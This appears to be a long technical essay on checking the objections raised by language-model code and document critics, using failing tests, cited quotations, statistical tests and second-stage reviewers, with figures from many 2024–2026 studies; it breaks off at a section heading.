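Running the code shows what it does, but someone still has to know what it should do. Testers call this the oracle problem. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of oracle. The implicit oracle covers failures such as crashes, which are wrong whatever the specification says. The general oracle is the behaviour people want, which is often vague and partly unwritten.

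Crashes are therefore the easiest evidence to accept, provided the input is legal. But many bugs never cause a crash, including the one in the faulty `max_product`, which always returns an ordinary number.

Illegal inputs are common even in published tests. Shi and colleagues checked the tests for 2,000 problems and found that 28.6% of the tests in CodeContests, a widely used dataset, broke the rules of their own problem. In TACO, another dataset, the figure was 18.2%. Illegal inputs can also make a test suite look better than it is. In a newer version of CodeContests with very few illegal inputs, removing them reduced the share of incorrect programs that the tests caught from 82.18% to 82.08%, because some incorrect programs had failed only on illegal inputs.

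A test can also expect the wrong output, as when the critic expected 10 from [5, 5, 2]. In VIBEPASS, the models wrote legal tests for 68.3% of the programs on average after calling them buggy, but wrote legal tests with the correct expected output for only 57.2%. About one legal test in six therefore expected the wrong output, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro it was nearly one in four. Such a test fails on correct code too, so without an independent oracle it looks like proof of a bug that doesn't exist.

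Bansal and colleagues could identify these tests because they had an accepted solution for every problem. Taking the expected output from a reference solution instead of the model eliminates the mistakes and recovers some true objections. The models reported the bug and found an input that exposed it for 55.9% of programs, compared with 49.9% when they also had to predict the correct output.

Bad tests also make repairs less likely to succeed when they are used to fix the code. On average, the models repaired 58.6% of buggy programs without a test and 51.8% when they wrote their own test first. When the tests were good, writing one made almost no difference (63.9% without and 64.2% with), so bad tests probably caused most of the drop.

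Even a reference solution can be wrong. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) describes five coding agents that searched for bugs in 20,375 submissions that contest judges had accepted. Together they found failing inputs for at least 906 submissions, or 4.4%, and a validator confirmed that each input was legal. A filter that takes its expected outputs from an accepted solution with a bug may reject a true objection or accept a false one.

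Other problems, such as "find any shortest route", have several correct answers. A checker that compares outputs character by character will fail a program that finds a shortest route other than the reference one. On 1,000 problems that needed a custom checker, the repairs by Shi and colleagues raised the share of correct programs that passed from 95.5% to 96.6%. The repaired checkers also caught more incorrect programs.

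Finally, the test itself may be wrong. Tests often replace part of a system with a mock, a simple stand-in such as a fake payment service that always approves. If the mock behaves differently from the real service, the test can fail even though the code is correct. Some tests check how the code works instead of what it produces, for example by requiring it to call a certain function exactly twice. These can fail when someone changes the code to get the same result another way. In the most extreme case, a checker fails every case in its task. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests checking programs written by language models, counts these checkers separately.

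A quick way to catch a faulty test is to run it on code that everyone agrees is right. If that code fails too, the test is at fault. When somebody has just changed a working program, the old version can sometimes be used as that code.

### Failing tests at Meta

Ordinary tests pass when they are first written and protect the code from later mistakes. When an engineer submits a code change, Meta also uses a language model to write "catching" tests, which are meant to pass on the old version and fail on the new one. Such a failure shows that the change altered the program's behaviour, but the engineer may have intended that.

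Becker and colleagues call every such failure a weak catch, and a failure that reveals a real bug a strong catch. They tried two ways of producing weak catches. The simpler one treats the change as if it were a bug, and asks a model for tests that tell the old version from the new. The other starts from the engineer's intention:

1. A model reads the change, its title and its summary, and infers what the engineer was trying to do.
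2. It lists ways in which somebody attempting this could go wrong.
3. It plants each of these mistakes in a copy of the old code.
4. It writes tests that pass on the old code and fail on the copy with the planted mistake.
5. The system runs these tests on the engineer's actual change and keeps the ones that fail.

The simpler method produced a weak catch for 4.0% of the changes it wrote tests for, and the intention-based method did so for 7.9%. Almost all weak catches were false alarms, so Meta sorts them with rules and a group of language models.

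The engineers wrote the rules after reading 600 weak catches. Some rules look for signs that the test is at fault:

- The program that runs the tests, or a web server it needs, has broken down.
- The model has built a mock or a set of test data incorrectly.
- The test insists on details of the implementation, such as the order of items or the number of calls to a function.
- The code hits a "not implemented" error that the engineer almost certainly put there on purpose.

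Other rules flag signs of a real bug. If an engineer only meant to tidy up the code or delete unused parts, any change in its behaviour is suspicious. A value that flips from true to false is also suspicious when nobody has edited the line that defines it.

The language models act as second-stage reviewers. They read the test, its result, the code change and the inferred intention, and judge whether the failure is unexpected. Discarding the lowest-scoring failures reduced the work for human reviewers by about 70%. Becker and colleagues believe that this lost no real bugs, but they don't report measuring this. They report that the models were over 98% precise at identifying false alarms, but point out that calling every failure a false alarm would also have scored well.

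The rules and the models agreed about as often as chance would predict. Becker and colleagues think each probably picks up something the other misses. Their best evidence is that, for the simpler method, the rules and the models both flagged signs of real bugs more often in changes that human reviewers had not accepted. However, those changes may have failed review for reasons other than bugs.

Human reviewers then decided which failures were worth raising. In September and October 2025 they contacted 41 engineers, and 8 confirmed a real bug, a precision of 19.5%. Four of these bugs would have led to serious failures in production. The 33 unconfirmed objections had also passed the screening and come with a test that really failed. Executable evidence is much weaker when nobody has written down what the code should do.

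Meta can accept this precision because a false alarm takes at most a few minutes to dismiss. The first message contains a description of the change in behaviour and a question about whether the engineer expected it. Only an engineer who is surprised has to look at the test. Being able to dismiss false alarms quickly lowers the break-even probability.

The time an engineer needs to check a failing test also depends on the question they have to answer. They can quickly say whether a value should now be false instead of true, but checking the order of items in a large data structure takes far longer. Becker and colleagues estimate that they can accept about ten times as many false alarms per real bug for the easy question. Meta (2026) notes in its announcement that the engineers don't have to maintain the tests either.

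The study gives no recall figure, and the method has gaps that screening can't fix. A bug that was already in the old version makes the test fail on both versions, so it never counts as a catch. If the bug is in a completely new feature, there is no old behaviour to compare with.

### Real flaws that the rule loses

Some real flaws have a failing input, but the critic can't reproduce the failure. In a race condition, the result depends on the timing of two operations. Suppose two people each try to withdraw $80 from an account holding $100. If both withdrawals check the balance before either one reduces it, both go through.

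If the unlucky timing occurs once in 10,000 runs, a critic that runs the test 1,000 times has only a 9.5% chance of seeing the failure. To have a 95% chance, it needs n runs, where:

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ = 0.05

n ≈ 30,000

Reproducing a failure that occurs with probability q per run generally takes about 3/q runs. A tool that forces the two operations into a chosen order can make the failure happen every time, but the critic has to know which order to force.

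Models often miss a real violation in a program because they don't consider the input or sequence of steps that triggers it. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) sorts 14 models' misses by cause. Failing to consider the trigger accounted for 51% of missed data races, where two parts of a program use the same memory without coordinating. A language model did the sorting, so the figure is approximate.

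Even when a critic does trigger a race condition, its test can look badly written because it fails on some runs and passes on others. Meta's rules count this flakiness as a weak sign of a false alarm.

Faults that depend on the environment are similar. A program might misread dates on computers with German settings, or lose data when the disk is full. Neither fault appears in a sandbox with American settings and plenty of disk space. The critic can still submit a witness if it's allowed to specify the environment along with the input, but somebody has to build that environment.

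Missing requirements are a harder case because no failing input exists. Suppose a company asks for a page that lets users reset their passwords by email, but forgets to say that the links should expire. The programmer builds the page as requested, and the links never expire. This is a real security flaw, but no input satisfies C and violates P, because P doesn't include expiry.

An evidence rule is useful because it discards objections based on invented requirements, like those in Jin and Chen's data. But it also discards the objection about the password links, because it can't distinguish an invented requirement from one that everybody forgot to write down.

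Poor design has no failing input either. If a programmer copies the same calculation into six places, the program works until somebody updates only five of them. Design objections can make up most of a critic's useful output. A strict evidence rule would have discarded most of the resolved GitHub Copilot comments that Cynthia and colleagues studied. It could have discarded far fewer of the Codex comments, which were mostly about code that didn't do what it should.

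The code's maintainers may still have little interest in an objection that passes the filter. According to *PROBE* (2026), frontier coding agents find different bugs from the ones maintainers fix.

### Searching longer or keeping a queue

The simplest remedy is to let the critic try more inputs. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) measures the effect for security tests. GPT-5.4 wrote tests to attack code it had written, and a verifier judged which attacks exposed a problem.

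| Tests requested | Tests written on average | Tasks with at least one flagged failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 20.2% |
| 2–5 | 4.0 | 26.9% |
| 5–10 | 7.6 | 36.1% |
| 10–20 | 14.7 | 40.3% |

Increasing the number of tests from about eight to fifteen added only four percentage points. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model, gained less across the full range of test counts, rising from 14.3% to 16.8%.

Some of the extra failures may be false, because nobody knew in advance which tasks had real problems. With more tests, the verifier has more chances to make a mistake. If a test on sound code has a 1% chance of wrongly passing the filter, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of fifteen such tests passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%. A larger search therefore needs a stricter validator and a better oracle.

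Unsuccessful searches for a failing input also cost the most. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) asks models to crash programs. In that benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 stopped early when it found a crashing input quickly, and tended to use up its whole budget on the hard challenges. Its average cost per challenge rose from $1.10 at the easiest level to $4.54 at the hardest. A false objection should be the most expensive to test, because there is no failing input to find and the critic searches until its budget runs out.

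The same money may be better spent on a different critic. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Codex found 589 of the faulty submissions, and the other four agents found at least 317 that Codex had missed. Running Codex again might have found some of these, but such a large number suggests that the agents miss different faults.

More searching doesn't help with objections about missing requirements or poor design. A team can put these unproved objections in a separate queue, where they don't interrupt anyone but somebody can still read them. The team then has to decide which ones are worth reading.

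Let p be the probability that an objection is true before the search, and r the chance that the search finds a failing input if the objection is true. Assume that the search never produces a convincing failure for a false objection. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that the objection is true is:

p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

Take an objection with a 20% chance of being true. The values of r below are invented, but the ordering is realistic.

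| Kind of objection | r | Chance of being true after a failed search |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output from a short function | 90% | 2.4% |
| Wrong output deep in a large system | 60% | 9.1% |
| Race condition | 10% | 18.4% |
| Missing requirement | 0% | 20% |

A failed search almost rules out the first objection but is almost no evidence against the last two. A queue that treats them alike would leave the race condition mixed in with objections that the search has effectively refuted. A team should therefore record what kind of flaw each objection alleges and how hard the critic searched, and start by reading the objections that a search was unlikely to prove. Running the search on a missing requirement or a design problem wastes money, so those objections can go straight to somebody who will read the code.

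## Requiring cited lines, quotations or statistical tests

Contracts and medical reports can't be run like programs to see whether they fail, but a critic can support an objection to one with a line number or a quotation. This proves less than a failing input does, because somebody has to check that the passage exists, says what the critic claims, and establishes the flaw.

Suppose a critic reads this account of a medical trial:

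1. In this trial, 80% of patients improved.
2. We enrolled 120 patients and followed them for a year.
3. Of the 105 patients who completed the trial, 84 (80%) improved.
4. The other 15 moved away before the final visit.

The critic raises four objections:

| Objection | Quotation | Does it exist? | Does it say what the critic claims? | Does it establish the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The account denies that anyone dropped out | "no patients withdrew" | No | – | – |
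| Line 3 has the wrong percentage, because 84 of 120 is 70% | "84 (80%) improved" | Yes | No | – |
| 15 patients disappear without explanation | "enrolled 120 patients" and "105 patients who completed the trial" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Line 1 overstates the result | "80% of patients improved" and "105 patients who completed the trial" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the objection to line 1 is true. The trial has results for 105 patients, and if none of the other 15 improved, the share who improved falls to 70%.

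A program can reject the invented quotation by searching the account for it with one line of Python, `quotation in account`. The other three objections pass this test. A careful reader of line 3 will see that the 80% is a share of 105 patients, not 120. The complaint about missing patients is harder to reject because the critic cited only lines 2 and 3, and the explanation is in line 4. Someone who read only the cited lines would accept the complaint.

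OpenAI's CriticGPT had to quote the code before each comment, but it still invented bugs. A quotation only shows that the code exists and can't confirm that it contains the bug described.

### Matching quotations and judging them

It's better to have a program check that a passage exists, because language models can be bad at it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested GPT-5 on checking legal citations, some of which pointed to the wrong page. In 92% of the hard cases where GPT-5 had missed a bad citation and the legal text contained a word-for-word quotation, the quoted words weren't on the cited page, so a text search would have caught the error. GPT-5 had claimed to verify content that wasn't there, in one case on a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City.

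But a search for the exact words rejects a lot of real evidence. In *TenetBench* (2026), which tests language models against professional codes of ethics, a judge model quotes part of an answer whenever it reports a violation. An exact search found only 62% of the judge's 1,343 quotations. Of the 506 that failed, 288 differed only because the judge had left out formatting symbols, 133 were shortened or reordered, and 85 didn't occur in the answer at all.

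A filter should therefore remove formatting before it searches for a quotation. Shortened quotations need more care because leaving out "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. The filter could return these to the critic with a request for the exact words.

Even when a quotation is real, it may not support the claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) used a judge model to check whether quotations supported medical claims, each of which had at least one quotation that had passed an exact search. By the judge's strict standard, the share of supported claims was 36% for GPT-4.1-mini, 62% for GPT-5.4-mini and 79% for GPT-5-mini. By a looser standard, it was at least 87% for each model. GPT-5.4-mini scored 77% on claims under 25 words but 52% on claims of 35 words or more, probably because longer sentences assert more things. A critic should make one short claim per objection, so that one unsupported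 detail doesn't lead to the rest being rejected.

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) separate the search for evidence from its judgement. Two model calls propose findings for and against a claim, each with quotations, and a program checks every quotation against its source. Another model call, the auditor, then judges what the quotation establishes, without knowing who proposed it or what it was supposed to show. The program accepts the finding only if the auditor's reading agrees with the original one. Hiding the original reading matters because earlier research found that including a score in a judge's prompt shifts its verdict towards that score, even when the judge is instructed to ignore it.

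The researchers tested this on 300 claims, with the same small model in every role. The procedure reached a verdict on 166 claims and was right on 78% of them. When asked directly, the same model reached a verdict on 203 claims and was right on 75%. The procedure got fewer claims right overall (164 against 186) because it abstained on almost half of them. Using the model's direct verdict whenever the procedure abstained gave 195 correct verdicts, but a gain that small over the direct verdicts alone could be due to chance.

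Using a larger auditor, or one from a different model family, made little difference to how often verdicts were right. In another test, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant evidence and left only passages written for other claims. The procedure and the models that answered directly still gave verdicts on between 7% and 14% of the claims. Some of those passages may have been relevant by accident, but the result suggests that a real quotation can seem to support a verdict it doesn't justify.

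### Objections as claims with witnesses

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the most general version of an evidence rule in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. They wanted to compare language models on mathematics too difficult for people to mark. A person who can't tell whether a 50-page proof is right may still be able to tell whether one step follows from the one before.

In their protocol, a critique consists of a claim c and a witness w. A verifier V, which can be a person or a model, examines the witness against the question q and the answer a, within a budget B of time or effort:

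Check_V(w; q, a, B) ∈ {upheld, rejected, unresolved}

A critique is valid only if the verifier upholds it. The definition also requires a sound verifier, one that never upholds an invalid witness, though no real verifier is perfect. An answer passes if no critic produces a valid critique arguing that it is wrong or too obscure to check, but passing doesn't prove the answer correct.

A critic can make three kinds of claim:

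- **Incorrect.** The answer contains a specific error. The witness may be a counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction.
- **Ill-posed.** The question itself is defective. The witness might be two readings of the question that lead to different answers.
- **Obscure.** The answer leaves out something a verifier needs. The witness points to the gap, such as a major claim with no justification or a symbol that the answer never defines.

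If the verifier finds the question ill-posed, the protocol drops it and nobody wins or loses. Otherwise the critic wins by showing that the answer is incorrect or obscure. The protocol also drops unresolved claims, so nobody has to decide whether to believe them.

Eight models wrote questions in 44 areas of mathematics, and each answered the others' questions. The model that wrote a question also critiqued the answers to it. If it objected to an answer, it and the model that gave the answer could debate for up to five turns each, and then the other six models judged the objection. Their verdict stood if it was unanimous, and people decided the other cases.

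The experiment began with 2,464 pairs of questions and answering models, of which 1,897 involved a question that survived criticism. The critics accepted 1,201 answers and objected to 618. The judges upheld 566 objections, rejected 10 and sent 44 to people. (The published figures differ by two.)

With so few rejections, this is a poor test of how the filter would handle a harsh critic. The critics had up to five attempts to check and revise each objection before submitting it. Some of the models were also weak, so there were many real errors to find. GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of questions correctly, according to GPT-5.4, which the researchers used as a proxy for ground truth.

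The rules for mixed critiques would cause trouble with a harsh critic too. If a critique identifies one real error and invents several others, the verifier upholds it. This is fine for deciding whether an answer is wrong, but someone using the critique to fix the answer would also get the false objections. Splitting each critique into separate claims avoids this. The protocol is stricter when a critique gives only wrong reasons, and rejects it even if the answer contains a different error.

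Marro and colleagues looked for errors the critics had missed by comparing pairs of unrefuted answers to the same question. GPT-5.4 judged 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%) incompatible, so at least one answer in each of those pairs had to be wrong. The rate was 14.5–18.3% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of the strongest models. The number of missed errors could be higher, because two answers with the same mistake are compatible.

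Checking a witness can still be slow. Including preliminary experiments, adjudicators judged 186 claims in about 90 hours, or roughly half an hour per claim. Some of that time was for second opinions. The adjudicators all had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science, and they could use any tool.

### Turning a criticism into a statistical test

A statistical model makes predictions about data, so a program can check some objections to it by calculation. Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, built an early system for this using GPT-4 Turbo. It works as follows:

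1. The critic reads a description of the data and the code of the statistical model, and proposes summary statistics that the model might get wrong.
2. It writes each statistic as a Python function.
3. A program calculates the statistic for the real data and for many artificial datasets that the statistical model generates.
4. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets whose statistic is at least as large as the real one.
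5. The program adjusts the p-values for the number of statistics tried, and keeps the objections whose adjusted value is no higher than a threshold α.

The adjustment is a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of statistics. Without it, a critic that tried enough statistics would eventually find one that looked wrong by chance.

For example, suppose a model assumes that the number of customers entering a shop each hour follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The critic objects that real customers arrive in bursts, and proposes the variance divided by the mean as its statistic. The real data gives 1.8, and only 3 of 1,000 artificial datasets give a value that high, so the p-value is 0.003. If this was one of 24 statistics, the adjusted p-value is 0.072, so the objection fails at a 5% threshold but passes at 10%.

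Li and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data about radon in houses. The statistical model left out whether each measurement came from the basement or the first floor, which affected the radon level. Of CriticAL's 20 objections, 5 passed the test, and 4 of these identified the missing factor. The fifth was correct that the model got the range of radon levels wrong, but didn't identify the cause. The critic's explanation therefore still needs checking, as it does with a failing input. Revisions based on the ordinary critic they used for comparison often added irrelevant factors as well.

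Li and colleagues then measured error rates on six pairings of data and models. In some, the model was right. In others, it had a known flaw, such as a bell curve fitted to data with more extreme values than a bell curve would produce. CriticAL proposed 24 statistics each time, and a model counted as flagged if any of them was significant. The false positive rate closely followed the threshold, so a 5% threshold flagged about 5% of sound models. They plotted the true positive rate without stating a figure, but at every false positive rate it was higher than that of a standard test that used only the mean and variance.

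A stricter threshold reduces recall. The following calculation shows by how much for an invented flaw that shifts its statistic by three standard deviations, assuming that the statistic follows a bell curve and that a one-sided test is used:

| Threshold | Chance of detection with one statistic | Chance of detection among 24 statistics |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 37% |
| 5% | 91% | 55% |
| 15% | 98% | 69% |

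The second column shows a problem for harsh critics, because each extra statistic makes the test harder for every objection to pass, including the true ones. A critic that proposes a few well-chosen statistics will have fewer true objections rejected than one that proposes as many as it can.

When Li and colleagues used CriticAL to improve models of real data, they raised the threshold to 15%, reasoning that a weaker objection might still lead to a better model. This was sensible because a program fitted and scored each revised model anyway, so a false objection mostly wasted computing time. The best revised model beat the original by more than two standard errors on 82% of the datasets.

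### Adding up evidence from several tests

Several tests together might settle an objection that one test is too weak to settle. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that runs tests one after another and stops once the combined evidence is strong enough. POPPER tests scientific hypotheses, such as whether a gene affects a disease, but the same method might work on a critic's objection, since the claim that an analysis has a flaw is also a hypothesis.

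For each hypothesis, POPPER tries to reject the null hypothesis, which is that there is no such effect. One agent designs a test, and a relevance checker discards it if the null hypothesis doesn't imply the result being tested. Another agent runs the test and calculates a p-value. POPPER then converts this into an e-value, using a number κ between 0 and 1:

e = κ × p^(κ−1)

The published example matches κ = 0.5, which makes the formula e = 0.5/√p. POPPER multiplies the e-values together and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 1/α, which is 10 when α is 10%.

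POPPER's statistical testing works like a series of bets. If the null hypothesis is true, each bet is fair or worse, so someone who starts with $1 has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $10. This limit holds no matter when they stop, so POPPER can check the evidence after every test without increasing its error rate. The design agent sees the data's column names but not their contents, so it can't choose a test because the answer looks promising.

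In the published example, the hypothesis is that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signal. The first test gives a p-value of 1, so the total falls from 1 to 0.5. The second gives 0.0088, which raises the total to 2.67. The third produces no p-value, and POPPER appears to have halved the total in response, judging by the final figure. The fourth gives 0.00047 and brings the total to about 31, so POPPER accepts the hypothesis.

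POPPER can accept a set of moderately significant results that CriticAL would reject, but it requires a much lower p-value when there is only one test. At a 10% threshold, three tests with p-values of 0.04 fail CriticAL's Bonferroni correction, because 3 × 0.04 is 12%. Under POPPER, each test has an e-value of 2.5, and their product is 15.6, which exceeds the required 10. If POPPER runs only one test, the p-value must be 0.0025 or lower, whereas an ordinary test needs only 0.1.

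Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on published findings from several fields (DiscoveryBench) and on two sets of hypotheses about genes that affect immune signals. They created false hypotheses by shuffling columns of the data.

| Version | False hypotheses accepted (DiscoveryBench / interleukin-2 / interferon-gamma) | True hypotheses accepted (same order) |
|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10% / 8% / 9% | 64% / 58% / 59% |
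| POPPER without the relevance checker | 13% / 34% / 30% | 61% / 90% / 72% |
| Fisher's method for combining p-values | 31% / 26% / 17% | 74% / 80% / 65% |

The full version kept false positives close to the 10% limit but missed about four in ten true hypotheses. Removing the relevance checker more than tripled the false positives on both gene sets, because an irrelevant test can give a significant result without establishing the hypothesis. Likewise, a quotation can be real without proving the flaw.

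The guarantee also depends on the agents running valid tests. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, POPPER accepted 78% of the false hypotheses about interleukin-2. The most common causes in an analysis of failures were misinterpreted p-values (36%) and tests unlikely to detect the effect (28%).

When Huang and colleagues allowed POPPER more tests, it found more true hypotheses and its false positives stayed under control. A longer search for a failing input, by contrast, can let more false positives through. *E-valuator* uses a similar sequence of tests to limit false alarms when a verifier scores an AI agent's work step by step.

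### Flaws with no line to cite

The account of the medical trial is also flawed because it never mentions a comparison group. The patients might have improved without treatment. No line contains this mistake, so a rule that requires critics to quote the faulty passage will discard the objection.

Marro and colleagues allow obscurity claims, which suggests that letting the witness identify a gap could be a remedy. The critic could cite line 1 and explain what is missing from it. If the journal requires every trial to report a comparison group, the critic could also quote that rule. A program can then confirm that the rule exists and search the account for words like "control" and "placebo".

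However, the account might describe the comparison group as "patients on the waiting list". The search would miss that phrase, so somebody still has to read the whole account, which takes longer than checking a cited line, especially in a long document. The critic also can't quote a requirement that nobody wrote down, such as the one that the password links should expire.

Other flaws are conflicts between two passages. For example, one file in a program might save prices in dollars while another reads them as cents. Each file looks fine by itself, so a critic required to cite one faulty line must blame one of the files or drop the objection. The rule should let the critic cite both lines and explain how they conflict. Software can check that the lines exist, but a reader has to confirm that the second file uses the prices saved by the first.

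Review software can also discard these objections by accident. Kodus, which makes an AI code reviewer, describes this happening in its own product in *We ran 20 experiments to improve AI code review recall*. The software could post comments only on lines in the code change, so when the reviewer found a bug but tied it to a line elsewhere, the software silently dropped the comment. Some of these findings had already passed the company's verification step. Kodus says fixing the problem recovered 11 real bugs in one evaluation, though it also says results varied by about six bugs between runs. A team can avoid this loss by recording the location of the evidence separately from the location of the comment.

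## Adding a second reviewer that checks each objection

Tests and quotations leave many objections unsettled, and a second-stage reviewer can judge those too. In the simplest version, a language model receives the work, the requirements and an objection, and judges whether the objection is true. If the critic claims that the median function reorders the caller's list, the reviewer only has to check that `sorted` returns a new list. This should be easier than the critic's job of searching the whole program for problems.

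A team building such a reviewer has to decide how many objections it judges at once, whether it sees the critic's reasoning, which model it uses, what tools it has, how many votes to take, and whether it is told to judge objections or to refute them.

### One objection at a time or a whole list

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, uses a filter that judges one comment at a time. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BitsAI-CR*, describe the code reviewer it belongs to, which works as follows:

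1. A program splits a code change into pieces and adds the functions around them.
2. RuleChecker, a language model with extra training for this task, looks for violations of 219 coding rules and writes comments.
3. ReviewFilter, a second model trained from the same base, reads a comment and answers yes (keep it) or no.
4. A program groups similar comments and keeps one from each group.

The developers added ReviewFilter because further training didn't stop RuleChecker from flagging nonexistent problems. In one case, its comment to a developer was to remove the underscore from a variable name that had none. In another, it flagged an unexplained number in the code, but the number was part of a function's name. Both mistakes are easy to see by comparing the comments with the code.

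Sun and colleagues tested both stages on 1,397 code samples, 767 of which broke a rule. The last two columns below are calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming each correct comment accounts for one violation.

| Comments | Precision | Recall | True comments kept | False comments kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57.0% → 65.6% | 45.5% → 39.8% | 87% | 61% |
| Code defects only | 53.9% → 68.9% | 43.7% → 33.8% | 77% | 41% |
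| Readability and maintenance only | 58.1% → 63.6% | 46.7% → 43.3% | 93% | 74% |
| All, from a version trained without the rules | 16.8% → 30.9% | 31.6% → 22.3% | 71% | 32% |

(The paper's prose gives slightly different figures for overall precision, 54.5% and 67.1%.) The filter removed more than half of the false comments about defects, but it also removed nearly a quarter of the true ones, and losing those usually does the most harm. A language model graded each comment against a known answer. Both stages were trained from that same model, so it may have been more likely to accept mistakes it would have made itself.

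After the launch, people labelled a sample of the live comments every day, and these labels became the main training data for the filter. Over 18 weeks, the precision of RuleChecker's comments rose from 27.9% to 62.6% before filtering, and from 35.6% to a peak of 75.0% after filtering. Most of the improvement therefore came from a better critic.

Sun and colleagues also tried three versions of the filter on 400 more samples. The share of false comments kept is again a calculation, which assumes that half of the samples were true, as the published figures imply for two of the three versions.

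| What the filter writes | True comments kept | False comments kept | Time per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer only | 77.5% | 45% | 1.7 seconds |
| Reasoning, then an answer | 81.8% | 43% | 31.0 seconds |
| An answer, then reasoning | 69.0% | 21% | 1.7 seconds |

ByteDance chose the last version. The model had learned to explain its answers, but in use the program needs only the first word of its output. A team that worries more about filtering out real bugs, and can wait half a minute per comment, would do better with the version that reasons first.

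Judging a whole list of objections at once takes less computation, because the model reads the code only once, and it lets the reviewer notice duplicates and contradictions. But some verdicts go missing. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) asked 14 models to judge feedback on students' programs, where one program could have several pieces of feedback. In 9.7% of cases, the verdict was absent or the researchers' software couldn't match it to a piece of feedback. A filter that reads lists therefore needs a rule for objections that get no verdict. Dropping them would lose true objections because of a formatting error.

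### A validator that rejected real bugs

In *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested a second reviewer on 45 real faults in C++ code, each of which had cost a short-video company money. Three copies of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, acted as critics. They scored each of their own comments from 1 to 7 on whether it was a nitpick, whether the problem was real and how serious the problem was. A merging step combined the critics' lists and dropped comments that only one critic had made. The second reviewer, a validator that was also Llama 3.1 405B, then went back to the code, rescored the remaining comments and removed those with low scores.

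The researchers varied how much code the models saw. "Faults found" is the share of the 45 faults that at least one comment identified, which the researchers call key-bug inclusion. The false alarm rate is the average share of comments on a change that were about something other than the fault, so some "false alarms" may have been useful. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Code shown to the models | Faults found | False alarm rate | Changes with only false alarms |
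|---|---|---|---|
| The changed lines | 13.33% → 11.11% | 96.74% → 90.11% | 39 → 37 |
| The function around them | 20.00% → 11.11% | 92.41% → 89.48% | 35 → 37 |
| Code that affects the changed variables | 31.11% → 20.00% | 87.81% → 75.37% | 30 → 30 |
| The same, plus the functions that the code calls | 31.11% → 20.00% | 89.41% → 77.96% | 30 → 29 |

The validator did worst in the second row, where it lost four of the nine faults the critics had found and lowered the false alarm rate by only three percentage points. The number of changes with only false alarms rose by two, so in at least two changes the validator must have removed the true comment and kept a false one. It did somewhat better with more code to read, but still lost five of fourteen faults. It may have shortened the lists of false alarms, but it hardly ever cleared one completely.

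The false alarm rate also makes the validator look better than it was. A change with no comments counts as having no false alarms, so a validator can lower the rate by deleting every comment. This happened to some extent when Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller model, played every role with the fullest code context. Its false alarm rate fell from 88.22% to 46.67%, but the number of faults it found also fell, from six to zero.

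Lu and colleagues give four reasons for the wrong rejections:

- The validator inherited context from earlier stages of the pipeline.
- Some comments pointed to slightly the wrong line.
- The input sometimes exceeded the length that the model could handle.
- The model's scores varied.

A team can avoid some of these losses by asking about the flaw and its location separately, so that a comment about a real bug isn't rejected for being two lines off. The length problem is another reason to avoid long lists. When each critic could pass on ten comments, with the fullest code context, the critics found 16 faults and the validator kept 6. With five comments each, they found 14 and the validator kept 9.

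### Whether the reviewer sees the critic's reasoning

Showing the reviewer the critic's reasoning can keep it from rejecting a true objection. For example, a security flaw may depend on a chain of six function calls, which a reviewer given only the conclusion may not find. But the reasoning may also lead the reviewer to accept a false objection, especially if the critic and reviewer are the same model. This is why Pavlíček and colleagues hid the proposed reading of each quotation from their auditor.

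The evidence that a fresh start helps is weaker than some papers suggest. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts. The same model then looked for errors under four conditions.

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, shown only the work | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
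| Same session that produced the work | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, shown the work and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Reviewing in the new session clearly beat a second review in the old one (p = 0.004). It did not clearly beat a single review in the old session (p = 0.26), although the first version of the paper claimed it did. Song later found that this claim depended on the first of three runs. He also excluded one run of the same-session review because 92% of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. *Refute-or-Promote* still cites the first run's result to support its own design.

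The comparison is also limited because the reviews in new sessions were in English while the others were in Korean, and because every reviewer was searching for errors, not judging someone else's objections. The experiment therefore supports starting a new session for a second review, but it doesn't show how much of the critic's reasoning a second-stage reviewer should see.

A follow-up experiment in *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) suggests one danger of showing a reviewer too much. The reviewer asked questions about the work, received answers and then reviewed the work again. In a pilot, it often criticised the answers instead of the work. In one example, three of its four new findings were about the answers. Telling it not to do this reduced false alarms only slightly, from 11.4 to 10.5 per piece of work.

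A second-stage reviewer could make a similar mistake by rejecting a real bug because the critic explained it badly, as with the claim that `max_product` fails on repeated numbers. A reasonable compromise is to show the reviewer the claim, its location and any witness, but not the critic's argument or confidence. The reviewer can request the argument if it can't decide.

### The same model or a different one

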